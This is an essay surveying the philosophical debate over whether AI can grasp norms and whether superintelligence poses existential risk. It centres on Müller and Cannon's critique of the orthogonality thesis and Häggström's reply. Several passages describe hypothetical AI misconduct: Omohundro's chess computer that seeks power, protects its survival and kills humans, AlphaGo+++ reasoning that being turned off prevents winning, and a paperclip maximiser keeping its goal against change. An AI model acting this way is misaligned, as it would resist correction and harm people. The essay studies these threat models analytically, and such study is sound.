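# Whether AI systems can grasp norms, values and reasons

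## What Müller's survey asks about norms and goals

Whether an AI system can grasp norms, values and reasons is an open question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence. Engineers usually give a system a goal, and the system finds ways to reach it. People also find ways to reach their goals, but they can ask whether a goal is worth having, and some of their goals matter to them. It is unclear whether a machine could question its goals in this way or have goals that matter to it. The question belongs to the study of normativity, which concerns how one ought to act, judge or value, rather than what is the case.

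Vincent C. Müller, professor of the philosophy and ethics of AI at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg, raises this question at the end of *Philosophy of AI* (2025), a survey that also covers perception, action, meaning, rational choice, free will and consciousness. Many citations date the survey to 2024 because Müller's final draft, from July 2023, lists it as forthcoming in a Cambridge handbook that year. Cambridge University Press published the chapter online in February 2025, and Wiley printed another version in its own handbook, also dated 2025.

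Conforming to a norm, understanding it and caring about it are different things, though easily confused. A vending machine that returns the right change conforms to the norm against cheating customers without having any concept of cheating. A shopkeeper who knowingly steals the change judges correctly what the norm requires, but the judgement does not move him. Another shopkeeper returns the change because it belongs to the customer. She conforms, judges correctly and acts on her judgement. A customer could not tell her from a shopkeeper who returns the change for fear of the camera, so good behaviour alone is weak evidence of the understanding or motives behind it.

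### Finding means to a given goal

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a standard rule for choosing when outcomes are uncertain. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the agent prefers it. It multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action:

EU(action) = Σ probability(outcome, given the action) × utility(outcome)

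A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose option A yields 10 paperclips with probability 0.8, option B yields 20 with probability 0.5, and each yields nothing otherwise. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as few as possible.

| Agent | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser (utility is the number of paperclips) | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 20 = 10 | B |
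| Minimiser (utility is minus that number) | 0.8 × −10 = −8 | 0.5 × −20 = −10 | A |

Two agents with different goals can both reason without fault. Calculating expected utility cannot favour one goal over the other, because the calculation takes each agent's utilities as given. The rule of maximising expected utility doesn't assume selfishness either. As Müller points out in *Philosophy of AI*, an agent may assign a high utility to someone else's happiness.

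The theory is still normative in a limited way, because a maximiser that took option A would be making a mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the idea from Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and not about ends, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave it axioms in the twentieth century. One axiom, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. Such axioms rule out certain combinations of preferences, but they allow an agent to want paperclips or to want none.

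Russell calls the engineering version of this idea the standard model of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a penalty for each stretch of road, such as its travel time, and looks for the route with the lowest total. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, the score that training maximises, and learns a way of acting that brings the highest expected total, with later rewards counting for less. Russell wants to replace this model because people rarely manage to state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people. These machines would still be trying to serve human preferences, and the design doesn't require them to have goals of their own.

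The standard model aims at instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to given goals in many environments. Müller illustrates differences in intelligence with animals at a window. A fly keeps bumping into the glass on its way to the light. A cobra tries to avoid the obstacle, a cat remembers it from last time, and a chimpanzee might realise that a stone would break it. A human might find the key. Each is better than the last at dealing with the glass, but in the example none of them has any reason to ask whether to go through.

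An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach a final one. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make more paperclips. Buying wire is an instrumental goal, which it will drop if scrap metal turns out to be cheaper. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

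Bostrom allows exceptions to the orthogonality thesis in extreme cases. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so giving a machine a particular goal could still be very hard.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. He distinguishes it from rationality because some philosophers think certain desires are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a side, because the man could be a superb planner either way. Some final goals could therefore be better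 than others and the thesis would still hold, as long as planning well doesn't require having the better ones.

### The paragraph on normativity

The one-paragraph section on normativity in Müller's *Philosophy of AI* starts from Russell's standard model. If people supply the objectives, AI is a tool with only instrumental intelligence. General intelligence, by which Müller means the broad human kind, also involves reflecting on goals, including which goals matter to the action at hand (his example is "food or shelter?") and which goals one should pursue.

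These questions differ more than the shared word "reflection" suggests. A cold and hungry animal may seek shelter before food without doubting that both are worth having. If both can be compared on one scale of utility, choosing between them is another calculation of expected utility. A delivery robot could make the same kind of calculation when it weighs a low battery against an unfinished round. But it could not use that scale to settle whether the deliveries are worth making, because the scale expresses the preferences in doubt. This question, about which goals to have, takes an agent beyond the standard model.

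Müller next asks whether a nonliving system can have "real goals" of the kind that choice and responsibility require. His example is goals that have subjective value to the system and that it recognises as important after reflection. He does not explain subjective value there, but the slides for his talk *On the role of ethics in (meta)cognition* (January 2022) clarify part of what he means. They contrast real goals with "as-if goals", setpoints that someone outside the system defines. A chess computer selecting a move and a robot returning to its charging station have as-if goals. A real goal has subjective value for the agent, and the agent aims for it and is aware of it. Müller adds that subjective value is not the same as a utility function, which rules out the reply that any maximiser already values whatever it maximises.

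In the slides, Müller allows that goals can come from choice or from natural processes, so a goal's origin does not settle whether it is real. Hunger, for example, is not chosen. If evolution can give an animal a real goal, we need a further argument to show that training could not give one to a machine. Müller does not offer one. His survey question is about nonliving systems, but he does not explain why life should matter or include it among the conditions he lists.

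Awareness looks like the smaller obstacle. Discussing consciousness in *Philosophy of AI*, Müller describes awareness as having states about one's own states and being able to remember and use them. He thinks this is feasible for an AI system with several layers. The harder issues are then subjective value and how much reflection a real goal needs. A dog that wants its dinner plausibly values it, aims for it and is aware of wanting it, so the dog has a real goal by the standard of the slides. But it probably does not reflect on whether dinner is important. The survey's example is therefore more demanding than the slides' standard, though Müller presents it only as an example, not a definition.

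### Rules, desires and responsibility

The paragraph relies on earlier parts of the survey, including one about rules. In the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers messages in Chinese by working through a book of instructions. Some critics of Searle reply that a computer must at least respond to its program as meaningful. Müller disagrees in *Philosophy of AI*. He argues that a computer does not follow the rules of its program but acts according to them because of how it is built, and that even this is true only if an observer interprets its states suitably. For example, the same row of switches, 1010110, can stand for the letter V, the number 86 or a shade of grey.

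Müller refers here to section 82 of *Philosophical Investigations*, where Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what we mean by the rule by which someone proceeds. It might be a hypothesis that fits what the person does, a rule the person looks up, or the one the person states when asked. A planet's orbit fits a hypothesis, but the planet does not look up a rule. Similarly, a filter that blocks every libellous sentence conforms to libel law but may have no grasp of it.

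As an argument about norms, though, the remark is limited because it concerns the rules in a program. People follow rules of conduct even though the neurons in their brains do not. Some of Searle's critics similarly argued that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man inside does not. Müller replies in the survey by asking why the whole should have a property that its processor lacks. That is a fair question, but it leaves open whether an AI system could follow a norm at some level above its program.

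Reflection on goals is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Müller's example is someone who likes meatballs but would prefer not to. Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other creatures in being able to want their will to be one way or another. He called a creature without this capacity a wanton, and the paperclip maximiser, as described so far, is one. He allowed that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants.

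However, second-order desires are not enough for a grasp of norms. Frankfurt noted that they need not express a moral stance. A man may wish, for example, that he were more ruthless. Engineers can also build a second-order structure. Müller mentions on his slides that second-order goals, which designers derive from human goals, are useful in adaptive control, and he lists them under as-if goals. An agent would count as grasping norms if it could revise its preferences because it had come to think them mistaken.

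Müller uses Frankfurt's idea in an account of responsibility. On this account, someone acts freely if she controls what she does, so that she could have done otherwise had she decided to (the control condition). She must also know what she is doing (the epistemic condition). A diner who avoids pork but eats meatballs without knowing they contain it meets the first condition and not the second. Neither condition requires an action without causes, a kind of freedom that Müller thinks "we do not get, and we do not need". Being a deterministic machine would therefore not disqualify a computer from responsibility, but the computer would still lack the necessary ability to assess its own preferences.

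### Moral agency and machine ethics

Müller concludes from this that an AI system that cannot reflect on its goals is not a moral agent, and that talk of a "machine ethics" for such systems would be empty. How much he is denying depends on what "machine ethics" means. He distinguishes a thin and a demanding sense of the term in his 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*.

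In the thin sense, an agent is anything that does something, and a machine counts as an ethical agent if its actions have ethical effects. Machine ethics is then the same as the ethics of design. The philosopher James Moor's 2006 scale begins at this level. Robot jockeys are ethical impact agents, a safe autopilot is an implicit ethical agent, and a program that uses formal methods to estimate utilities is an explicit one. The highest level is the full ethical agent, such as an average adult, who makes ethical judgements and can usually give a reasonable justification for them.

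In the demanding sense, machine ethics would be ethics for machines that can deserve praise and blame. According to Müller's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such a machine would need knowledge and control. It would also have to meet a normative condition, the ability to act on reasons and especially on preferences it has reflected on, and be able to suffer or feel joy. His conclusion in the survey concerns only this kind of machine ethics, so engineers can still ask how a car should brake for pedestrians, whether or not machines can have real goals.

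Moor's description of a full ethical agent mentions judging and justifying but not acting on the judgement, so an agent that justified its judgements well but did not follow them would qualify. Müller's normative condition is stricter because it requires acting on reasons. He finds it "tempting to say" that current AI has mere preferences and no real values.

The paragraph in *Philosophy of AI* ends with the broader claim that normative reflection has a function as an elementary part of a cognitive system, human or artificial. Müller barely argues for this. He says that similar considerations apply in aesthetics and politics, without giving a case, and he does not say what the function is. He gives a possible answer in his slides, where he lists "normative metacognition", the ability to reflect on one's goals, among the things that make humans so successful. But success has to be measured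 against some goal. If reflection is useful because it helps agents succeed, it is one more means to a goal, and a designer working within the standard model could want it for that reason. Müller has not yet said what other point it might have. He supports the premise that general intelligence includes such reflection at all with a footnote to the paper in which he and Michael Cannon had argued for it.

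## Müller and Cannon's argument that general intelligence includes reflection on goals

In the paper cited in the footnote, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the usual argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and find that it relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Michael Cannon was working under Müller's supervision at Eindhoven University of Technology. The journal *Ratio* published the paper online in July 2021 and in print in March 2022. Critics of the case for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction, have mostly made their points in the media, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, name Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly exceptions.

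### The standard argument

The argument begins with the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine far better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a more intelligent successor, which could do the same, and humans would soon be far behind. Good called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

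Losing control of a machine might do no harm if the machine were reliably ethical. The argument therefore needs a second premise, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis supplies it. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the whole as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control (the singularity claim).
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
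3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon assume that the exceptions Bostrom allows are paradoxical cases and not ethical limits.

As stated, the argument has a gap because its second premise concerns only what is possible. Müller and Cannon gave a tighter version in the discussion under Cannon's forum post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* (2021). Its first premise is that humanity faces an existential risk if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goal. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and the conclusion is that humanity faces the risk. They doubt that a single superintelligent system could be both out of human control and capable of having any goal.

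A reader of the post objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence could escape human control. The authors replied that they had meant it definitely would, but conceded that the argument might not need such a strong claim.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

An argument is invalid if an important word changes its meaning between the premises. For example, banks lend money and the Rhine has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the Rhine's banks lend money. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes its meaning in a similar way, though less obviously.

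Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" in the singularity claim to mean general intelligence. They quote Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Such an agent would be like a human but more intelligent. In the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom defines his terms, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence.

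Müller and Cannon's examples of the instrumental notion include AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A better optimiser collects more reward in more environments, but such a system cannot revise its reward function. This limit comes from the model, not from decision theory itself. They cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who notes that nothing in the formal theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities instead of its probabilities. He finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected this possibility.

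Müller and Cannon accept both premises when "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. They agree that a generally superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of control, and that an agent with instrumental intelligence could have any goal. But these two claims do not imply that a generally superintelligent AI could have any goal, so the conclusion does not follow.

One might try to close the gap by treating instrumental intelligence as part of general intelligence. A generally intelligent agent would then have instrumental intelligence too, and the orthogonality thesis would seem to apply to it. Müller and Cannon reply that the thesis would hold only for the instrumental part. The ability to drive a bus, for example, is compatible with any route, but a competent bus driver also knows which route to take, so it does not follow that a competent driver might go anywhere.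 This reply works only if the rest of general intelligence limits an agent's goals, as knowing the route limits where the driver goes. To show that it does, Müller and Cannon turn to human reflection.

### If both premises concern general intelligence

The argument would be valid if both premises concerned general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis would then mean that an agent with every human ability and more could still have any goal. Müller and Cannon doubt this because humans can reconsider their goals. People whose goals conflict have to decide which is more important. They also criticise goals on ethical grounds and imagine moral progress for themselves and their societies. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to ask why she was doing it. A superintelligence that exceeds human performance in virtually all domains would presumably be able to ask this too.

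What could stop it from changing its goals? Müller and Cannon list four possible answers:

- Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
- They are able to, but would not do so.
- They would reflect on their goals but never revise them.
- They would revise their goals but not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon give all four answers the same short reply, that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. They conclude that anyone who wants to apply the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence would need substantial new arguments. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) later examined the four answers separately in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and argued for a version of the third.

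The human example shows that some intelligent agents can revise their goals, but the orthogonality thesis allows for that. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky presents the thesis as a statement about the whole space of possible designs, which is true if at least one possible agent combines high intelligence with the goal in question. The thesis would still hold if many superintelligences revised their goals but one did not. Müller and Cannon could reply that the risk would be small if agents that don't revise their goals were rare, but one species is weak evidence for what most superintelligences would do.

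It is also unclear which goals humans revise. A reader of Cannon's post suggested that a person raised to make paperclips may have done it to please her parents. In that case, if she stops after leaving home, she has dropped an instrumental goal and may have kept the same final goals. Müller and Cannon replied that they had no theory of goals, or of whether some goals must stay fixed for an agent to judge anything. Some human cases do look like changes in final goals. Bostrom mentions a person who decides to have a child and expects to value the child for its own sake later, though she may not particularly value it yet.

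Even if a superintelligence revised its final goals, the new ones might be no better. Readers of the post pointed out that people reflect on ethics and still disagree, and that two nationalists from rival countries could become more intelligent without either changing sides. Müller and Cannon replied that "one might say" they assume the results of reflection are not random. They also wondered whether the standard argument contains an assumption about moral reasoning that they had not discussed. Their own argument seems to depend on such an assumption too, because reflection makes an AI safer only if it tends to lead to goals compatible with human survival.

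### If both premises concern instrumental intelligence

The argument would also be valid if both premises concerned instrumental intelligence. In that case the orthogonality thesis would be true, but the singularity claim would be doubtful. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible, though they suspect it would need to understand other agents and their ethical reflections. They ask how such a system could become dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero already played board games better than any human, but a chess program of this kind has no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like.

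To threaten anyone, the program would have to leave its frame, the range of considerations it treats as relevant to its task. The term comes from the frame problem in AI. According to Müller's *Philosophy of AI*, this was originally the technical problem of how to update a system's beliefs after an action without listing everything that had stayed the same. A robot that moves a cup should record the cup's new position without checking whether the walls have changed colour. Philosophers broadened the problem into the question of how an agent can tell what is relevant.

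The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer whose only instruction is to maximise its chess performance. After improving itself, it realises that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would help. It might then study its opponents' psychology and finally conclude that killing all humans is the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that the computer becomes dangerous only when it leaves the frame of chess moves and considers the wider world.

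Humans also step outside the frame of a game, sometimes for other reasons. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy themselves. A player may also feel obliged to stop playing to attend to something more important.

Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. He has to consider many things, including his own survival, but always to serve the goal he was given, and his problem stays much the same. The general has to work out what the problem is as the battle changes. She decides which goals matter now and may realise it is better to withdraw and lose a battle to win the war. In their view, calling both problem solvers misses the difference between optimising within one frame and moving among many.

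In this story, however, the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She gives up the battle to win the war, much as a paperclip maximiser gives up wire when scrap metal is cheaper. She is flexible about instrumental goals, which the orthogonality thesis allows. The adult who lets a child win is a better example, because the adult gives up winning for something else they care about. But the adult may have valued the child's enjoyment more than winning from the start.

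Müller and Cannon object that defenders of the standard argument need a system that can widen its frame a great deal but never far enough to question its final goal. They ask why a system that can realise it needs electricity would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals, and write that the line between the two "seems to be arbitrary".

### The thoughts of AlphaGo+++

To illustrate the limits of instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program with instrumental superintelligence. They list fourteen thoughts, of which four are supposedly accessible to the system under the standard argument and ten are not. The table paraphrases some of them.

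| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| If I rob a bank, I can bribe my opponent and win. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, since this would make winning more likely. | Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. |
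| | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| | Some goals are better than others. |

The second column mixes predictions with value judgements. The thought that world domination may cause suffering is largely a prediction, and a system planning to dominate the world would probably have to make it, if only to anticipate resistance. The thought that some things are more important than winning is a value judgement. The system might understand this judgement, or predict that humans would make it, without accepting it. Even if it did accept the judgement, that might not move it to stop playing.

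On this view, the line need not be arbitrary. An agent that wants only to win at Go has a reason to think about anything that affects its chances, including electricity, bribes and human morality, but it has no such reason to ask whether winning matters unless asking would help it win. Müller and Cannon come close to allowing for this kind of agent. They say that notions of intelligence may form a continuum from the strictly instrumental to the unlimited consideration of goals, and that there may be technical ways to design a system in between, but they do not pursue this. A system that thinks freely about means but keeps its final goal fixed is what defenders of the standard argument have in mind.

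### Their reading of the orthogonality thesis

Much of the paper depends on a strong reading of the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon write that the thesis "denies any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals". In the discussion under Cannon's post, they repeated that, as they interpret the thesis, an agent cannot even consider certain thoughts, such as that a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader answered that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it.

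Bostrom's wording supports the reader, since it concerns an agent's final goals and not the questions it can ask. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, likewise thinks the thesis allows for a superintelligence that is able to reconsider its final goals but has no desire to. Yudkowsky defends a strong form of the thesis, on which an agent could pursue paperclips without any "weird defects of reflectivity". On these readings, a superintelligence could have every human ability to reflect and still keep its goal, so Müller and Cannon would have to show that using the ability would change the goal.

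Müller and Cannon's point about the two definitions has more support in the text. Bostrom allows that an agent could be a flawless instrumental reasoner and still lack some faculty needed to fully understand objective moral facts, if there are any. Such an agent would not have general intelligence of the human kind, as Müller and Cannon understand it, but it might still count as a superintelligence, because Bostrom's definition requires better performance only in "virtually all" domains.

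Whether an AI counts as intelligent may also matter less than what it can do. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants only paperclips but can build Dyson spheres, structures around a star that would capture its energy. He argues that defining intelligence to exclude this AI would not make it any less powerful. Müller and Cannon would need to show that an AI could not become so capable without coming to question its goal.

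### Two attempts to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might rescue the standard argument. One is that no goal is better than any other. Comparing two utility functions would require a further goal as a standard, and on this relativist view no standard has authority over the rest. People who think they reflect on their goals would then be mistaken, and a superintelligence could not do it either, so the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence.

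This assumption would also change what a warning about existential risk means. Someone who gave the warning could say only that extinction is bad by her own standards, and she would have no way to argue with a person who welcomed it. Müller and Cannon object that defenders of the standard argument have neither stated the assumption nor justified it.

Yudkowsky denies that the orthogonality thesis requires relativism. In his account, a paperclip maximiser calculates which actions lead to more paperclips, without judging that paperclips are worth more than people. The result would be the same if human life were objectively more valuable. If he is right, defenders of the argument don't have to accept the relativism that Müller and Cannon say it requires.

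While discussing relativism, Müller and Cannon remark that there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might accept them. They do not advocate this view, and they note that such an extinction might not harm anyone. They would also hesitate to call it a "risk" if it were best. But the remark shows that an AI could reflect on its goals and still choose human extinction.

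The other possible repair is to assume that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. It might correctly judge that it ought to do something but have no inclination to do it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. According to Müller and Cannon, Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and David Hume denied this. Bostrom says his thesis does not depend on Hume being right. For example, even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them.

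Müller and Cannon reply that with this repair, the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If a superintelligence could know that killing people is wrong and still lack any motive to refrain, it might be dangerous for that reason alone. Relativism, by contrast, would keep the thesis by ruling out reflection on goals.

Müller and Cannon also ask whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligent AI could lack motivation, and whether such an AI would be an existential risk. The last two questions seem to concern an AI with no motivation at all, which might do nothing. But an AI could lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to win at Go. This version of the repair requires only that moral insight without moral motivation is possible. If the repair works, Müller and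 Cannon will have shown that the standard argument needs a different second premise, and its conclusion could still be true.

### What the paper leaves open

Müller and Cannon conclude that there is, as yet, no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They do not conclude that AI is safe, and in the discussion under Cannon's post they denied having said that it poses no existential risk. As Dung notes, they consider the orthogonality thesis false only in the sense of "intelligence" that would make the standard argument valid.

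Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps even a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They think this would not result from a singularity, and that controlling AI would be a very different problem. They also allow that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a sound argument. Because so much is at stake, they think the risk is worth investigating.

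In the forum discussion, Müller and Cannon admitted that they had left instrumental intelligence somewhat under-defined. They had roughly pictured it by asking what they would do if they had a given utility function. They doubted that imagining oneself inside a machine shows what a current or future machine would do. They said that people who describe AI in terms of instrumental intelligence should give an account based on the machines that engineers are building.

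## Replies that moral insight need not change an agent's goals

Müller and Cannon said that defenders of the standard argument would need substantial new arguments to show that a generally intelligent agent could have any goal. Two months later, in September 2021, Häggström replied that a superintelligence could understand ethics better than any human and still turn people into paperclips. It would know that people consider this wrong, but that knowledge would give it no reason to stop.

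### Why an agent might keep its goal

Häggström considers the four possible obstacles to goal change that Müller and Cannon listed. He rules out an inability to reflect, because humans can reflect on their goals and a superintelligence must match them. He also rules out an agent that revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system's actions aim at. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal, which may depend on its design.

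That leaves the possibility that the agent would reflect and keep its goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips. A future self that cared about ecosystems would make fewer paperclips, so the maximiser decides against the change. This instrumental reason to keep a final goal unchanged is called goal integrity.

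Goal integrity has exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser obeys because obeying leads to more paperclips, so its final goal changes without any moral insight.

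The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched from paperclips to protecting ecosystems for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer protects his claim by definition, since any agent that revises its goal after moral reflection is counted as having had a different goal from the start. It doesn't show which of the two agents engineers are likely to build.

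### Considering a thought and accepting it

Müller and Cannon asked why their imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, could think of robbing a bank but could not think that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" in two senses. It is weakly accessible to an agent that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible to one that can also conclude that it is true. Any thought humans can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but greater intelligence can make a false thought less strongly accessible. For example, an intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese but will not conclude that it is.

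Häggström argues that for an agent that wants only to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans did not change the number of wins, the killings would have zero utility, and the agent would be right to reject the idea that their utility was negative.

This argument works only if the agent's own goal fixes the meaning of "utility". Müller and Cannon said in the forum discussion that in another item on their list they meant utility in Jeremy Bentham's sense, which concerns pleasure and pain. Häggström considers this reading too, and grants that the program could discover that killing all humans would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, but he expects it to reply, in effect, "so what?" The disagreement is then about what would motivate the AI rather than what it can know.

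Häggström also rejects the distinction between instrumental and general intelligence. Every aspect of intelligence he can think of would serve some goal, so he suggests treating all intelligence as instrumental. The two premises of the standard argument would then use "intelligence" in the same sense. He also suggests that people change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, and that the maximiser has no such confusion.

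However, an ability that serves a goal may also have other effects. Moral reasoning could help a Go program predict its opponents and also lead it to doubt that winning matters. To rule this out, Häggström needs the stronger claim that an agent always reasons in the service of a goal it already has. Müller and Cannon deny that humans always reason this way.

### Objections from the forum discussion

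A reader of Cannon's post offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample to the idea that reasoning about goals makes them unstable. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent, with limits on computing time and program length. It would still need far too much computation to build, but the reader considered it clearly superintelligent and its goal stable. Another reader answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show that goals stay stable under such reasoning. Müller and Cannon added that their paper makes this point.

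The answer is right, but AIXI-tl still counts against their doubt that instrumental intelligence alone could pose an existential risk. Unlike a chess program, which is limited to the board, AIXI is designed to learn about whatever environment it is in. If such an agent could become powerful without ever reflecting on its goal, its inability to reflect would not protect anyone.

Reflection might also come too late. One reader described, without endorsing it, a view on which a Go-playing AI destroys all life, spends 30 million years proving theorems about Go, and only then realises that Go doesn't matter.

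Müller and Cannon concede that the argument may not need an AI that is "definitely" out of control. A risk requires only a sufficient chance of harm, so the argument also doesn't need an AI whose goals are certain to be bad. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a modest reading of the orthogonality thesis, on which high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Answering a warning based on this reading would require showing that intelligent agents revise bad goals reliably and in time, not just sometimes.

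### The Moral Realism Tall Order

Häggström admits that most of his defence would fail if three controversial claims were all true. He calls their combination the Moral Realism Tall Order:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

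If the Tall Order holds, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would give up its goal, unless objective morality happened to favour paperclips. Häggström concedes that his answer to Lindenfors is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which the Tall Order denies. The appeal to goal integrity has the same weakness. It assumes that the maximiser would judge a new goal only by how many paperclips would result, which is true only if moral truths can't motivate it.

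*Against Coercion* (2026) also relies on moral realism, arguing that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But it also holds that people deserve praise and blame only because they can break moral rules. A genuine moral agent could then know the objective values and violate them, so realism and moral agency would not guarantee good behaviour.

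Even the full Tall Order might not save humanity. Bostrom considers the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence might then convert all available matter, including people, into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Bostrom proposes a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for humans and other animals. Müller and Cannon had written that people who warn of existential risk don't hold the view that human extinction would be sad but ethically best. Häggström points out that Bostrom's passage comes very close to that view.

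Häggström also describes an intermediate case, based on comments by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. An AI that revises its goal may eventually settle on one. If the orthogonality thesis is true, it could settle on almost any goal. If the Tall Order is true, it can settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. In the intermediate case, there could be several stable goals, and the AI's starting goal would determine which one it reaches. Designers would then have to find a starting goal that leads to a good one.

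This case fits the human evidence better than either extreme, because people revise their goals and still disagree. Müller and Cannon would also be right that reflection changes goals, but that would not make a superintelligence safe.

Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the risk from AI without reducing it to zero. He puts the existential risk over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

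### Railton's link between moral and general learning

Moral and general intelligence might also be connected even if there are no objective moral truths. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features may have a common root. If so, engineers could not remove an AI's ethical sensitivity without seriously damaging its other abilities.

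Railton's evidence comes from humans. Research finds that psychopaths, despite their reputation for cold rationality, have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. Railton accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but he argues that exploiting a community of inquirers is easier than building one, and that human problem-solving depends on such communities. For example, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn faster than cars that each used its own data to gain an advantage over the others.

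This evidence supports a link in humans, but the same brain disorder could impair both moral response and planning without either depending on the other. The argument about communities shows that even a selfish agent has an instrumental reason to cooperate, but that reason would disappear if the agent no longer needed its partners.

Dung (2024) notes that Railton's hypothesis is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. The hypothesis conflicts only with the assumption that an immoral superintelligence is reasonably likely. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* draws a similar distinction between the claim that most combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible and the claim that all are about equally likely. An argument for existential risk needs more than the first claim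 but doesn't need the second.

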